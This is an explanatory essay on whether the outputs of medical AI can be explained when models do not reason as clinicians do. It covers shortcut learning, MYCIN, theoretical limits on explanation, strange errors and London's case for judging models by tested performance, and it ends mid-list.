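# Whether medical AI decisions can be explained when the AI does not reason as clinicians do

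## Medical AI, clinical reasoning and what an explanation is

Medical AI is software that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray, a blood test or a written record, and produces an output relevant to the patient's care. That output might be a probability of disease, a warning, a draft report or a suggested treatment. Programmers once wrote the steps from information to output by hand. Most systems now in use are learned models, in which a computer has set the numbers governing those steps by fitting them to past cases. A model can have millions of these numbers, and none of them has to correspond to anything in a medical textbook. Doctors, philosophers and engineers therefore disagree about whether anyone can explain such a model's output, whether anyone needs to, and what would count as an explanation.

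The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-based medical devices it has authorised for sale. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 and cardiology for 154. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices for the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and does not claim the list is complete (FDA, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* web page). Some decision-support software also falls outside the FDA's remit because Congress excluded it from the definition of a device. One criterion for exclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's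 recommendation.

By Mesko's count, no authorised device uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or draws images. Doctors use it anyway, mostly for paperwork and reading. In the American Medical Association's survey of 1,692 US physicians, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80 per cent said they use some form of AI at work, double the share in 2023. Documentation and summaries were the most common uses. (TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 72 per cent of 2,051 respondents for the same survey, perhaps because the larger group includes residents and students.) Use has since moved closer to patient care. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, November 2026) reported a new survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions.

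### How a trained model gets from an X-ray to a number

A hypothetical example is a classifier of standard design for pneumothorax, a condition in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly or wholly collapses.

The X-ray reaches the program as a grid of brightness values. At 512 by 512 pixels that makes 262,144 numbers; call the whole list x. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, for instance one that turns every negative value into zero. For the layer as a whole:

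h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁)

Here W₁ holds the weights, b₁ holds the constants, and f is the simple function. The second layer does the same to h₁, the third does the same to the second layer's output, and so on. The last layer produces a single sum z and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The program reports p as its score for pneumothorax. If the hospital has set the threshold at 0.5, the program flags a score of 0.91.

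The weights start out as random numbers. The developers collect past films, perhaps a hundred thousand, each with a label y that is 1 if a radiologist reported a pneumothorax and 0 if not. For each film, the training program computes p and then a penalty, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when p is close to the label. It works back through the layers to find how changing each weight would change the penalty, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. This procedure is called backpropagation. *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues, 2017) describes how, as the weights change, units inside the network come to represent features of the task that nobody chose.

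Any pattern of pixels that separates the two groups of films will lower the penalty, whether or not it has anything to do with lungs or air. Suppose most of the pneumothorax films came from an intensive care unit whose portable X-ray machine prints a small mark in the corner. The mark would then separate the films rather well. Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

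A person with full access to the network can print every weight and still be unable to follow how it gets from the film to 0.91. This is called opacity, and an opaque model is called a black box. The name is a little misleading, because everything inside the model may be open to inspection. According to Holzinger and colleagues, the trouble is that the units in the top layers are abstract, so a human who can see the film cannot perceive what those units stand for.

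A language model is also made of layers of fitted weights, but its input is text split into words and fragments of words, and its output is a probability for each fragment that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This lets it take a patient's whole record and a question and return a diagnosis, a plan and a paragraph of reasons. It generates the reasons fragment by fragment, just as it generates the diagnosis, without separately inspecting the weights. The FDA's device centre set out the practical differences in August 2026. They include open-ended inputs, varying outputs for similar inputs, and errors that can look entirely credible, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The X-ray classifier, by contrast, answers one question and normally gives the same film the same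 score twice.

### How clinicians reason

A tall young man comes to an emergency department with sudden pain on one side of his chest and shortness of breath. An experienced doctor may quickly think of pneumothorax because he resembles patients she has seen before. This is pattern recognition, and she may not be able to say which features prompted it.

She will also keep other possibilities in mind, such as a clot in the lung, a heart attack or pneumonia, and look for findings that tell them apart. Fever would favour pneumonia. Quiet breath sounds on the painful side would favour pneumothorax. Bayes' rule gives the formal version of this testing of hypotheses:

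odds after the finding = odds before × (how common the finding is with the disease ÷ how common it is without)

If the odds of a pneumothorax start at 1 to 4, and quiet breath sounds on one side are eight times as common with a pneumothorax as without one (an invented figure), hearing them raises the odds to 2 to 1. Few doctors do this calculation at the bedside, but they follow the same logic when they choose the test that best distinguishes between the possible diagnoses.

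An explanation can also describe the mechanism. Air outside the lung removes the suction that holds it open, so the lung shrinks under its own elasticity, and letting the air out should allow it to expand again. Knowing the mechanism helps clinicians see where to intervene, but how much of this knowledge medicine requires is disputed. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) review the philosophical literature in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*. They describe an influential position, held by Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, that a causal claim needs both a mechanism and statistical evidence, because correlations can arise without any mechanism and a mechanism that nobody has checked against patients may not operate as described. Mattioli and Pelillo also point out that the relevant cause depends on the task. An emergency physician looks for the nearest cause she can alter, while a specialist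 in preventive medicine looks further back, to habits and inherited risk.

Finally, the doctor may have to justify her decision to a colleague. A surgeon on the telephone, for example, wants to hear that the film shows the edge of the lung with no blood vessels visible beyond it. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) call this peer-to-peer explanation and distinguish it from a teacher's explanation to a student and from explanation in the strict scientific sense. It works because the surgeon has the same concepts and would draw the same inference from them. A model and a clinician have a common basis when they share concepts and steps of inference in this way, so that one can follow the other's reasoning.

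Her explanation to the surgeon need not describe how she reached the diagnosis. She may have recognised the pattern first and found the lung edge afterwards. Holzinger and colleagues concede that experts often cannot explain their own decisions, so it would be unfair to compare the machine with a clinician whose reasoning is fully visible.

### MYCIN and the network without rules

MYCIN was an expert system of the 1970s, a program built from rules that specialists supply. It identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics. One of its rules, in paraphrase, was that if an organism takes up the Gram stain, is round, and grows in chains, then there is evidence that it is a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules whose conclusions gave an organism's identity, checked their conditions, and asked the doctor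 for any missing facts. The doctor could ask why a fact was needed, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply.

This was possible because, as Holzinger and colleagues write, early systems of this type performed logical inference on symbols that people can read, and so could supply a trace of their steps. The common basis existed from the start because people had typed it in. The trace could show that the rule about chains had applied, but not why streptococci grow in chains (they divide along a single axis). MYCIN's readable rules also did not bring it into routine clinical use. Holzinger and colleagues suggest this may be because it stood apart from other systems and its knowledge base took so much work to maintain.

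The pneumothorax classifier has no such rules to list. Its closest equivalent to a trace is the long series of multiplications and additions that produced 0.91. That record is complete and accurate, but a doctor cannot use it. Holzinger and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the missing link between the machine's terms and the expert's. An explanation of something a person has said already refers to a human model of the world, but to explain a machine's output, somebody must first supply a causal model or a mapping between the two sets of terms.

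Some writers doubt that such a mapping exists, arguing that the machine searches a far larger configuration space than any clinician could. A configuration space is the set of all possibilities under consideration, which may be inputs, candidate models or courses of action. If the inputs are 512-by-512 images with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 631,000 digits.

### Four things a person may want

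Someone who asks for an explanation of the score of 0.91 may want any of the following:

- to predict the output, for this film or the next one
- to know the cause of the output inside the model
- to have a medical reason for it
- to know how often such outputs are right

Suppose the trained weights give the mark in the corner a great deal of influence. A man in intensive care has an X-ray, the classifier returns 0.91, and he does have a pneumothorax.

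A nurse could have predicted the flag because she has noticed that nearly all films from her ward get one. She knows nothing about the mark, has no medical reason to offer, and has never checked how many of the flags were correct.

An engineer covers a printed mark in the corner of a chest X-ray and runs the network again. The score for air in the chest drops from 0.91 to 0.12, then returns to 0.91 when she restores the mark. She now knows that the mark drove the output in this case, but she has no medical reason for the score, because a printed mark is not evidence of air in the chest. She also cannot tell how often the network's flags are right, or predict the score for an X-ray from another ward that has no mark, where the score depends on other pixels.

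The radiologist points to the edge of the lung and the dark area beyond it. That is a sound medical reason for the diagnosis, but we learn nothing about the network from it, because he would have given the same reason if the classifier had returned 0.09.

Meanwhile a statistician has run the classifier on 1,000 films from patients who were not in the training data, 100 of whom had a pneumothorax. It correctly flagged 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 45 of the other 900, so two flags in three were right. She needed only the outputs and the confirmed diagnoses. This is validation, which means measuring a system's performance on patients it was not trained on. Validation also includes randomised trials of what happens to the patients. Her result applies to the group she tested. Where only 20 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same rates of detection and false alarm give 18 correct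 flags and 49 wrong ones, so only about one flag in four is right. If the hospital then buys a portable machine that prints no mark, the rates may also change, which the engineer could have warned of but the statistician could not have predicted from her results. The new machine would be a distribution shift, a difference between the patients or equipment a model was trained on and those it is used with.

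For most authorised devices, there is little evidence of benefit to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. He linked 34 to registered prospective trials and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The usual route to market partly explains this. Of the 1,614 devices in Mesko's count, 1,553 came through a procedure in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, generally without a new clinical trial.

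Suppose the software vendor presents the radiologist's words as the explanation for the score. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation sounds right to a clinician, and faithfulness is the degree to which it accurately describes what produced the output. The radiologist's words would be plausible but not faithful. The engineer's finding about the mark is faithful, at least for this film, but no clinician would find it a plausible basis for a diagnosis. Mattioli and Pelillo warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may produce misplaced confidence. Holzinger and colleagues make a related distinction between explainability, which in their technical sense identifies the parts of a model that contributed to an output, and causability, the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding.

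The vendor's text and the engineer's finding are both post hoc explanations, which are accounts of an opaque model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, which needs no separate account because its computation is simple enough for a person to follow. Holzinger and colleagues give linear regression and decision trees as examples. A score that adds two points for quiet breath sounds on one side and one point for sudden pain would also qualify. The explanation of such a model is faithful because it is the computation itself, but the computation may not make medical sense. If the developers fitted the points to the same films, the score might well add two points for a mark in the corner, but anyone who read the score would see that it did.

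Reading a model in this way can be part of an audit, which is a structured search for a system's errors, their causes and the patients they affect, carried out by someone who can act on the results. The doctor on the ward has the narrower task of appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The statistician can tell her that one flag in three is false, but not whether the flag in front of her is false.

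## The view that machine and clinician share no common basis

On one view, asking for the model's reasons would not help the doctor with the flagged film, because the model has no reasons that she could follow, however much time she had and however good the software for extracting them. People who hold this view often point to scale. A learned model works on thousands of numbers at once, and its weights are one of an enormous range of possible settings, while a doctor works with a handful of findings and three or four candidate diagnoses.

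No single author seems to have argued the whole case from start to finish. Its parts come from sociology, philosophy and computer science, and several of the people who supplied them were not writing about medicine. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. A learned model computes its output from relations among a very large number of values at once, whereas a person reasons with a few named things at a time.
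2. No person or group of people could examine every step of that computation, even with full access and expert training.
3. Some of the quantities on which the output depends match no concept that clinicians have, and nobody can translate them into such concepts.
4. An account short enough for a clinician to follow must therefore omit part of what the model does, and it omits more as models grow.
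5. For some patients, the omitted part decides the output.

Conclusion: for those patients, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and intelligible to the clinician.

### Where the premises come from

The contrast between calculation in many dimensions and human reasoning goes back to the sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) apply it to medicine in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. A doctor may be unable to see how a system reached its output because she lacks technical knowledge, or because a company or government conceals the details. Technical education and disclosure would solve these problems, but they would not address the deeper cause, which is that people do not reason the way machine learning optimises over a great many variables. For example, training a system on images does not favour combinations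 of pixels that people have names for.

Doctors cope with limited time and memory by attending to a few informative cues and stopping when a diagnosis is good enough. *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of a paper from *The Lancet Digital Health*, calls them ecologically bounded, meaning that they use their knowledge and surroundings to narrow down the options. AI models are dataset-bounded, meaning that they use whatever correlates with the labels, including shortcuts. As models become more accurate, the cues they use may differ more from those doctors use, but this is a conjecture. The opposite could happen wherever the most reliable cue is one that doctors already use.

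The claim that nobody could examine every step comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. He was writing about computer simulations, most of which are too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce, but his definition also fits neural networks. If a network performs four billion multiplications on one image, a person doing one a second, day and night, would need about 127 years to repeat them.

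How much of a computation a person needs to understand depends on which of its elements are relevant. Humphreys notes that one person may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention, and that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of an instrument needs to know what happens between its input and its output. The doctor doesn't need to know about the four billionth multiplication, which she has no reason to doubt the computer did correctly. She wants to know whether the dark area beyond the edge of the lung affected the result. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water and producing a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence. Physicists can still use the concept of temperature to explain a good deal about the water without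 reading the tape. So a process that is essentially opaque at the level of individual steps may still have a good explanation at a higher level, provided suitable concepts are available there.

This view depends mostly on the premise about concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the issue in terms of sets. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's internal activity, what causes its outputs.) Let M be the set of concepts that the machine uses and H the set that the human understands. The two share the concepts in M ∩ H. The remainder, M \ H, contains concepts that the machine uses and the human does not have. The human could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. *Alien concepts* are the ones in M \ H that nobody can translate into human terms, even though the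 model's output depends on them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three tests, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, to judge whether a classifier has a concept. To pass them for the lung edge, a network would first need a pattern of internal activity that correlates with a visible lung edge on the film. It would also need to perform worse when a researcher removes that information from the pattern. Finally, when the researcher copies the pattern from a film with a visible edge into the processing of a film without one, the network should tend to treat the second film as if it had the edge. The tests don't require the feature to have a name, so a network could pass all three for a feature of chest X-rays that no radiologist has ever described.

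A feature without a name is not necessarily alien. Radiologists have named new signs before, and some researchers have tried to teach machine concepts to human experts. Showing that a concept is alien requires showing that it cannot be translated, and the failure to find a translation so far is weak evidence of that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the contrary of the view that networks contain many alien concepts, and call their conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Its weak form holds that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form and leave the matter to later work. Nobody has yet established or refuted the premise that some concepts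 are untranslatable.

### Counting the possibilities

A more popular version of the argument does without concepts and relies on numbers. Suppose a clinician records 20 findings, each present or absent. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far more than any doctor will meet in a career. Images are much worse. A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures is

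256^50,176 ≈ 10^120,836

No person could survey a configuration space of this size, so people may infer that a machine able to handle it must reason in a way no human could follow.

The arithmetic is correct, but the radiologist is looking at the same picture. Her screen could also have shown any of about 10^120,836 pictures, nearly all of which look like static, and she does not need to survey them to report the one in front of her. A large number of possible inputs does not require a complicated rule either. The rule "flag any patient with at least ten of the 20 findings" flags 616,666 of the combinations and passes the other 431,910, and applying it to any of them only requires counting to ten.

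The space of inputs is distinct from two other spaces that people may have in mind when they say a machine considers more possibilities than a person can.

One is the space of candidate models, which the training program searches before the system is used on any patient. Even with just 20 findings, a rule has to assign "flag" or "pass" to each of 1,048,576 combinations, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number with 315,653 digits. With 100,000 cases in batches of 100, and 50 passes through the data, training adjusts the weights 50,000 times and so visits only 50,000 models, each slightly different from the one before. The final model may do something as simple as counting to ten.

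The size of this space matters in another way. Imagine that the 100,000 training cases all show different combinations of findings. The labels then determine the correct output for those combinations but not for the other 948,576, so 2^948,576 different rules fit the training data perfectly. Some of these rules make medical sense, but a great many do not. The labels alone give no reason to prefer the rules a doctor would recognise, although the network's design and training method will favour some rules over others. This seems to be the best argument from numbers alone. It gives a reason to expect that a trained model *may* lack a common basis with the clinician, since nothing in the training procedure requires one. Experiments on what medical models rely on are needed to establish whether a given model lacks it.

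The other space contains courses of action, and systems differ in whether they search it. The pneumothorax classifier does not. Once trained, it performs the same sequence of operations on every film and outputs a number, without testing a collapsed lung, pneumonia and a clot in turn and choosing the best explanation. In this respect, the emergency doctor with her list of rival diagnoses considers more possibilities than the classifier.

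A treatment-planning program may well work by searching. Suppose a radiotherapy program can set each of ten beams to one of five strengths, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible plans. It might score many thousands of them and keep the best, which no human planner could do by hand. The reason for the choice may still be short, for instance that of all the plans giving the tumour its full dose, this one gave the spinal cord the least. An oncologist can understand that reason without seeing the rejected plans. She would find the choice harder to understand if the score came from another opaque model, but that difficulty would come from the scoring and would remain even if there were only two plans to compare.

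Reasoning language models, which generate a long working text before their answer, lie somewhere in between. Some systems built on them generate several attempts and select one, so they explore alternatives while in use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explaining the network alone may be insufficient for a system with loops of this kind, or for one that combines several models, because the whole system produces the behaviour. The working text uses words that a clinician knows, but it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

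### Explanation as compression

The premise that a short account must omit something has a more mathematical basis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe explanation as a form of compression. A table of a pendulum's position at every hundredth of a second could fill a book, but an equation and the starting conditions reproduce the whole table. Someone who has the equation understands the pendulum better than someone who has only the table. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but generally no easier to understand.

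A clinician can read perhaps a page about a model while the patient waits. If the model has millions of weights, that page must be a lossy compression of it, which leaves out detail. A page about a model with ten times as many weights would seem to leave out even more.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a formal version of the argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation g were simpler than the model, so that K(g) < K(f), but gave the same output on every input, then the shortest program for g would also compute f, contradicting the definition of K(f). Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore give a different output on at least one input.

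Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance and its environment. They prove that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and an explanation completely faithful to the model's behaviour. Because interpretability is hard to define, they work with shortness, on the ground that an explanation too long to read or remember cannot be interpretable. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

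(average log perplexity) + (length of a completely faithful explanation) ≥ (average complexity of the right answer, given the input)

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the right answer. Its logarithm can be thought of as the number of extra bits someone with the model's probabilities would need to write down the right answer. This suggests why the inequality should hold. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate those probabilities, so the explanation and the extra bits together describe the right answer. Their combined length therefore can't be less than the length of the shortest description of that answer.

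Suppose a system drafts discharge letters, and a correct letter, given the patient's record, takes at least 8,000 bits to describe on average. If the model's log perplexity is 3,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs about 5,000 bits. At eight bits per character, that is 625 characters, or a fairly short paragraph.

The example shows how weak a constraint the inequality may be in medicine. Writing an answer out in full is always one way to describe it, so the right-hand side can hardly exceed the length of the answer. A classifier that answers "flag" or "pass" outputs a single bit, so the inequality puts practically no limit on how short a faithful explanation could be. The constraint is stronger for systems that generate images or very long texts, or if one treats the answers for a long series of patients as a single output. Suzuki and Wang mainly have language and image generation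 in mind.

The result in *The Limits of AI Explainability* covers classifiers, but it concerns perfect agreement on every possible input. An explanation that is wrong on only a few films in a million, or only on images of static, still counts as imperfect. The number of weights also does not determine K(f). A network with ten million weights might have learned only to count to ten, in which case K(f) is tiny and one sentence explains the model completely. A larger model is harder to explain only if the extra weights make its behaviour more complicated, which may often be the case, though the theorem does not show it.

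The proofs do give reason not to expect a complete account of a complex model on one page. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and that regulators should assume that explanations are not completely faithful. Hatherley and colleagues worry that, because a post hoc explanation only approximates the model, the doctor may not know how close the approximation is and has two uncertain outputs to judge instead of one. But neither these points nor the proofs show that the part an explanation leaves out decides the output for a particular patient, and the argument against a common basis depends on showing this.

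### Predicting, explaining and checking

Clinicians may be able to understand a model's conclusion even if none of them could have predicted it, and someone may be able to tell whether it is right even if no clinician understands it. Some people infer otherwise, but chess illustrates how these inferences can fail. A strong engine can play a move that astonishes a grandmaster. If she could predict all its moves, she could play as well as it does, so she should expect some surprises from any system that outperforms her. Yet she can predict with great confidence that the engine will beat her. After playing through the next dozen moves, she can often see why it made the surprising one. For example, it may have taken away a square that her knight needed later.

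So an unpredictable output can still be explained afterwards. Someone can also predict outputs without being able to explain them, like the nurse who could predict the flags from her ward but did not know what caused them.

The chess analogy has limits. The grandmaster and the engine share the board, the rules and the aim of checkmate, so they start with a good deal of common basis. The engine can also display the moves it expects to follow, while a classifier that returns 0.91 has no such sequence to display. And the reason the grandmaster finds for a move may not be how the engine chose it. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes why a reasoner arrived at a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. The grandmaster has found a justification, which is probably enough for her purposes. A justification might also be enough for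 the doctor, if she could find one.

The inference that the machine's decisions are uncheckable is weaker still, because a result can often be checked without following the route to it. If a model flags a pneumothorax that nobody can see on the film, an ultrasound or CT scan can show whether there is air around the lung. A physicist can recalculate the dose that a radiotherapy plan will deliver to the spinal cord without knowing how the program found the plan. But medicine offers fewer clean checks than chess, where every game ends with a result. If a program recommends surgery over drugs and the patient dies after the operation, nobody learns what the drugs would have done. A prediction of heart failure within ten years may take ten years to check, and treatment in the meantime can prevent the event and make the prediction look wrong. In cases like these, where doctors feel the lack of a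 common basis most, they have to rely on the system's record with other patients or on reasons they can assess.

### Strange errors

A physician who disagrees with a colleague can ask him what he saw. In *Percentages and reasons*, Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) start from an argument by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens that she cannot do this with a black box. They use a distinction from the theory of knowledge between first-order and higher-order evidence. Seeing the rain is first-order evidence that it is raining. A friend's report of rain is higher-order evidence, because it is a sign that someone else has evidence. The output of a black box is like a report from a friend who refuses to answer questions. If the output conflicts with the physician's diagnosis, she has the images, the history and her own examination to support her diagnosis, and the system's success rate to support the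 output.

Some disagreements of this kind are easy to settle. If the AI is right less often than the physician, she can keep to her own diagnosis, and if it is always right, she should always adopt its output. If the two are equally reliable, she can re-examine her evidence and stay with her diagnosis if she finds nothing amiss. Herrmann and colleagues think the usual case will be an AI that is right more often than the physician, but not always, for example 95 per cent of the time compared with her 85 per cent.

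These figures are averages, and the physician can judge how well her own applies to the case at hand. She knows whether she is tired, whether the images look familiar, and whether this is a textbook case. She cannot do the same for the AI, because it sometimes fails where no person would. Herrmann and colleagues take an example from Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs, in which an image classifier labelled a dragonfly as a manhole cover with a stated probability of 99 per cent. If the physician knew that a case was easy for her and very hard for the AI, she could dismiss its output. But she could not have foreseen an error like this one, so she cannot tell which cases are hard for the AI. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that her position is rationally irresolvable, and that it is unfair to make her ultimately responsible for the AI's mistakes.

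Experiments give some evidence that strange errors can be foreseen. In studies by Zhou and Firestone (2019) and by Nartker and colleagues (2023), people could predict how image classifiers would go wrong. Herrmann and colleagues reply that hospital images are a harder test. The pictures in the experiments differed in obvious ways. Some were in colour and some were not, and a bus might appear in a snowstorm instead of a bus park. Differences between radiological images are much harder to see. The participants also knew what the pictures showed and had only to guess whether the classifier would get them right, whereas a physician consults the AI partly because she is unsure of the answer. This reply seems fair, but it shows only that the result might not carry over to medicine. Researchers would need to test clinicians with medical images to find out.

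The word "irresolvable" is also too strong. Suppose the physician and the AI answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 patients, so that exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. At the rates above, the physician is wrong about 150 patients and the AI about 50. If the AI's errors are as unlike the physician's as possible, the two never err on the same patient. They then disagree about 200 patients, and the AI is right about 150 of them. If instead the physician also makes all 50 of the AI's errors, they disagree about 100 patients and the AI is right every time. A physician who knew only the two success rates should therefore side with the AI, which will be right in at least three disagreements out of four.

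A physician usually also knows whether a case looks easy to her. Suppose that among 1,000 cases that do, she is wrong about only ten, while the AI is still wrong about 50. If their errors never coincide, they disagree about 60 patients and she is right about 50 of them, so she should side with herself. She therefore needs the AI's success rate on the cases that *she* finds easy, but often has only its overall rate. A hospital could measure the rate she needs by asking physicians to record their answers and their confidence before they see the AI's output, without having to explain any of the errors, including the strange ones.

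Such a measurement would hold only while conditions stayed the same, and Herrmann and colleagues have a stronger point here. A distribution shift, such as a new camera or contrast medium, can make a model less accurate while people still read the images as well as before. Some disturbances are invisible. In one well-known demonstration, researchers added faint noise to a picture of a panda, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon. They designed the noise to cause the error, but a change of equipment may have a similar effect by accident. The physician has not seen the training data, so she may not know that anything has shifted. Software for detecting such shifts exists, but it is far from perfect and may reduce the model's accuracy.

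An explanation might not help the clinician. Suppose the AI supplies a heat map, which highlights the regions of the image that influenced its output, and the highlighted tissue is far from the suspected tumour. She might dismiss this as a mistake. But severe chronic diseases affect the whole body, and a model that takes in the entire image could have picked up a real correlation that nobody has noticed before. The map shows which pixels were influential but not why. According to Herrmann and colleagues, adding similar cases from the training data would not settle the matter, because she would still have to work out whether the pattern was a coincidence. That would take research that a treating doctor can hardly be expected to do. A human colleague could have told her that he knew of such a correlation.

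Herrmann and colleagues add in a footnote that the impasse arises only if the physician cannot invalidate the output by gathering more evidence. With a suspected pneumothorax she usually can gather more, and she may already have examination findings that the AI never received. Open-heart surgery leaves no time for this. Herrmann and colleagues describe a system that recommends a stitch pattern during heart valve repair, when the surgeon has minutes to act and cannot stop to discuss alternatives. An explanation would be of little use to him even if he shared every concept with the machine. For such situations they suggest limiting the physician's ultimate responsibility and raise the possibility of placing more of it on manufacturers and healthcare institutions.

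## The view that tested performance is enough

A surgeon who has only minutes to choose a stitch pattern can judge an AI system only by its past performance. Some philosophers and physicians think that a good enough record justifies any doctor in using an opaque model, even one who has time to ask questions. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the subject and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They describe London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first.

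### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

London starts with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a thicker beam because she knows the loads, the materials and the laws that connect them, and can calculate what a thinner beam would do. Doctors can seldom explain their treatments this way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add the example of paracetamol, whose mechanism researchers still do not fully understand.

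Doctors' theories about how treatments work have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that this was false. Oncologists treated end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow, based on a theory of drug action that also proved false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, and researchers stopped the trial early. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers had reason to expect each one to work.

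London concludes that the result of a careful trial is often better founded than the theory meant to explain it. So where medicine lacks causal knowledge, testing should justify the use of a model, and a doctor should not assume that a model she understands is safer than a more accurate one she does not. Suppose an opaque model finds 900 of the 1,000 cancers in a screening programme, while a readable one finds 870 with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the readable model means missing 30 more cancers, so its defenders have to say what patients get in return. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if there is no assurance of such a benefit.

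He also thinks a readable model can mislead people into treating its associations as causes. In one model, a negative cocaine test was associated with a higher chance of readmission to hospital, which doesn't help anyone prevent readmissions. A more famous model predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

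Many writers take the asthma case as a reason to insist on models that people can read. London replies that the scores correctly predicted who would die under standard care and were wrong only as predictions of who would die without it. He recommends working out which question the data can answer, testing the model on that question and using it for nothing else. But somebody has to notice that the two questions differ. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, says that anyone with some knowledge of the lungs could spot the fault about asthma, but he worries more that an opaque model may contain any number of other faults that nobody has spotted.

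London wants developers to specify a model's task as narrowly as a drug label specifies a condition, test the model on several data sets, and find the circumstances in which its accuracy breaks down. A trial should then compare the model with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and hospitals should keep auditing it. Very few products have passed tests like these. Lunde found only three FDA-cleared devices that anyone had evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. London's argument therefore gives little support to most of the opaque models now on sale.

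The comparison to lithium also has a problem. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she knows why she prescribed it to this patient, and she would reconsider if he were much older than anyone in the trials. A critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote points out that she has no such knowledge of the factors behind an AI system's output. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she can with the people in a drug trial. This works for age, ethnicity and anything else the developers record and publish, but it would not help with the mark in the corner of the X-ray, because nobody would think to list it.

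### What makes a process reliable

London's argument is about medicine, but Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads the time off a good clock is justified in believing it, even if she has no idea how the clock works. Durán and Jongsma call their version *computational reliabilism*. On this view, if a system for setting chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor is justified in trusting the dose it gives.

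She then needs grounds for thinking that the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma propose four kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators. The following illustrations use the chemotherapy system:

- *Verification and validation.* Engineers check that the program performs the calculation they intended, and researchers compare its doses with what proved right for real patients.
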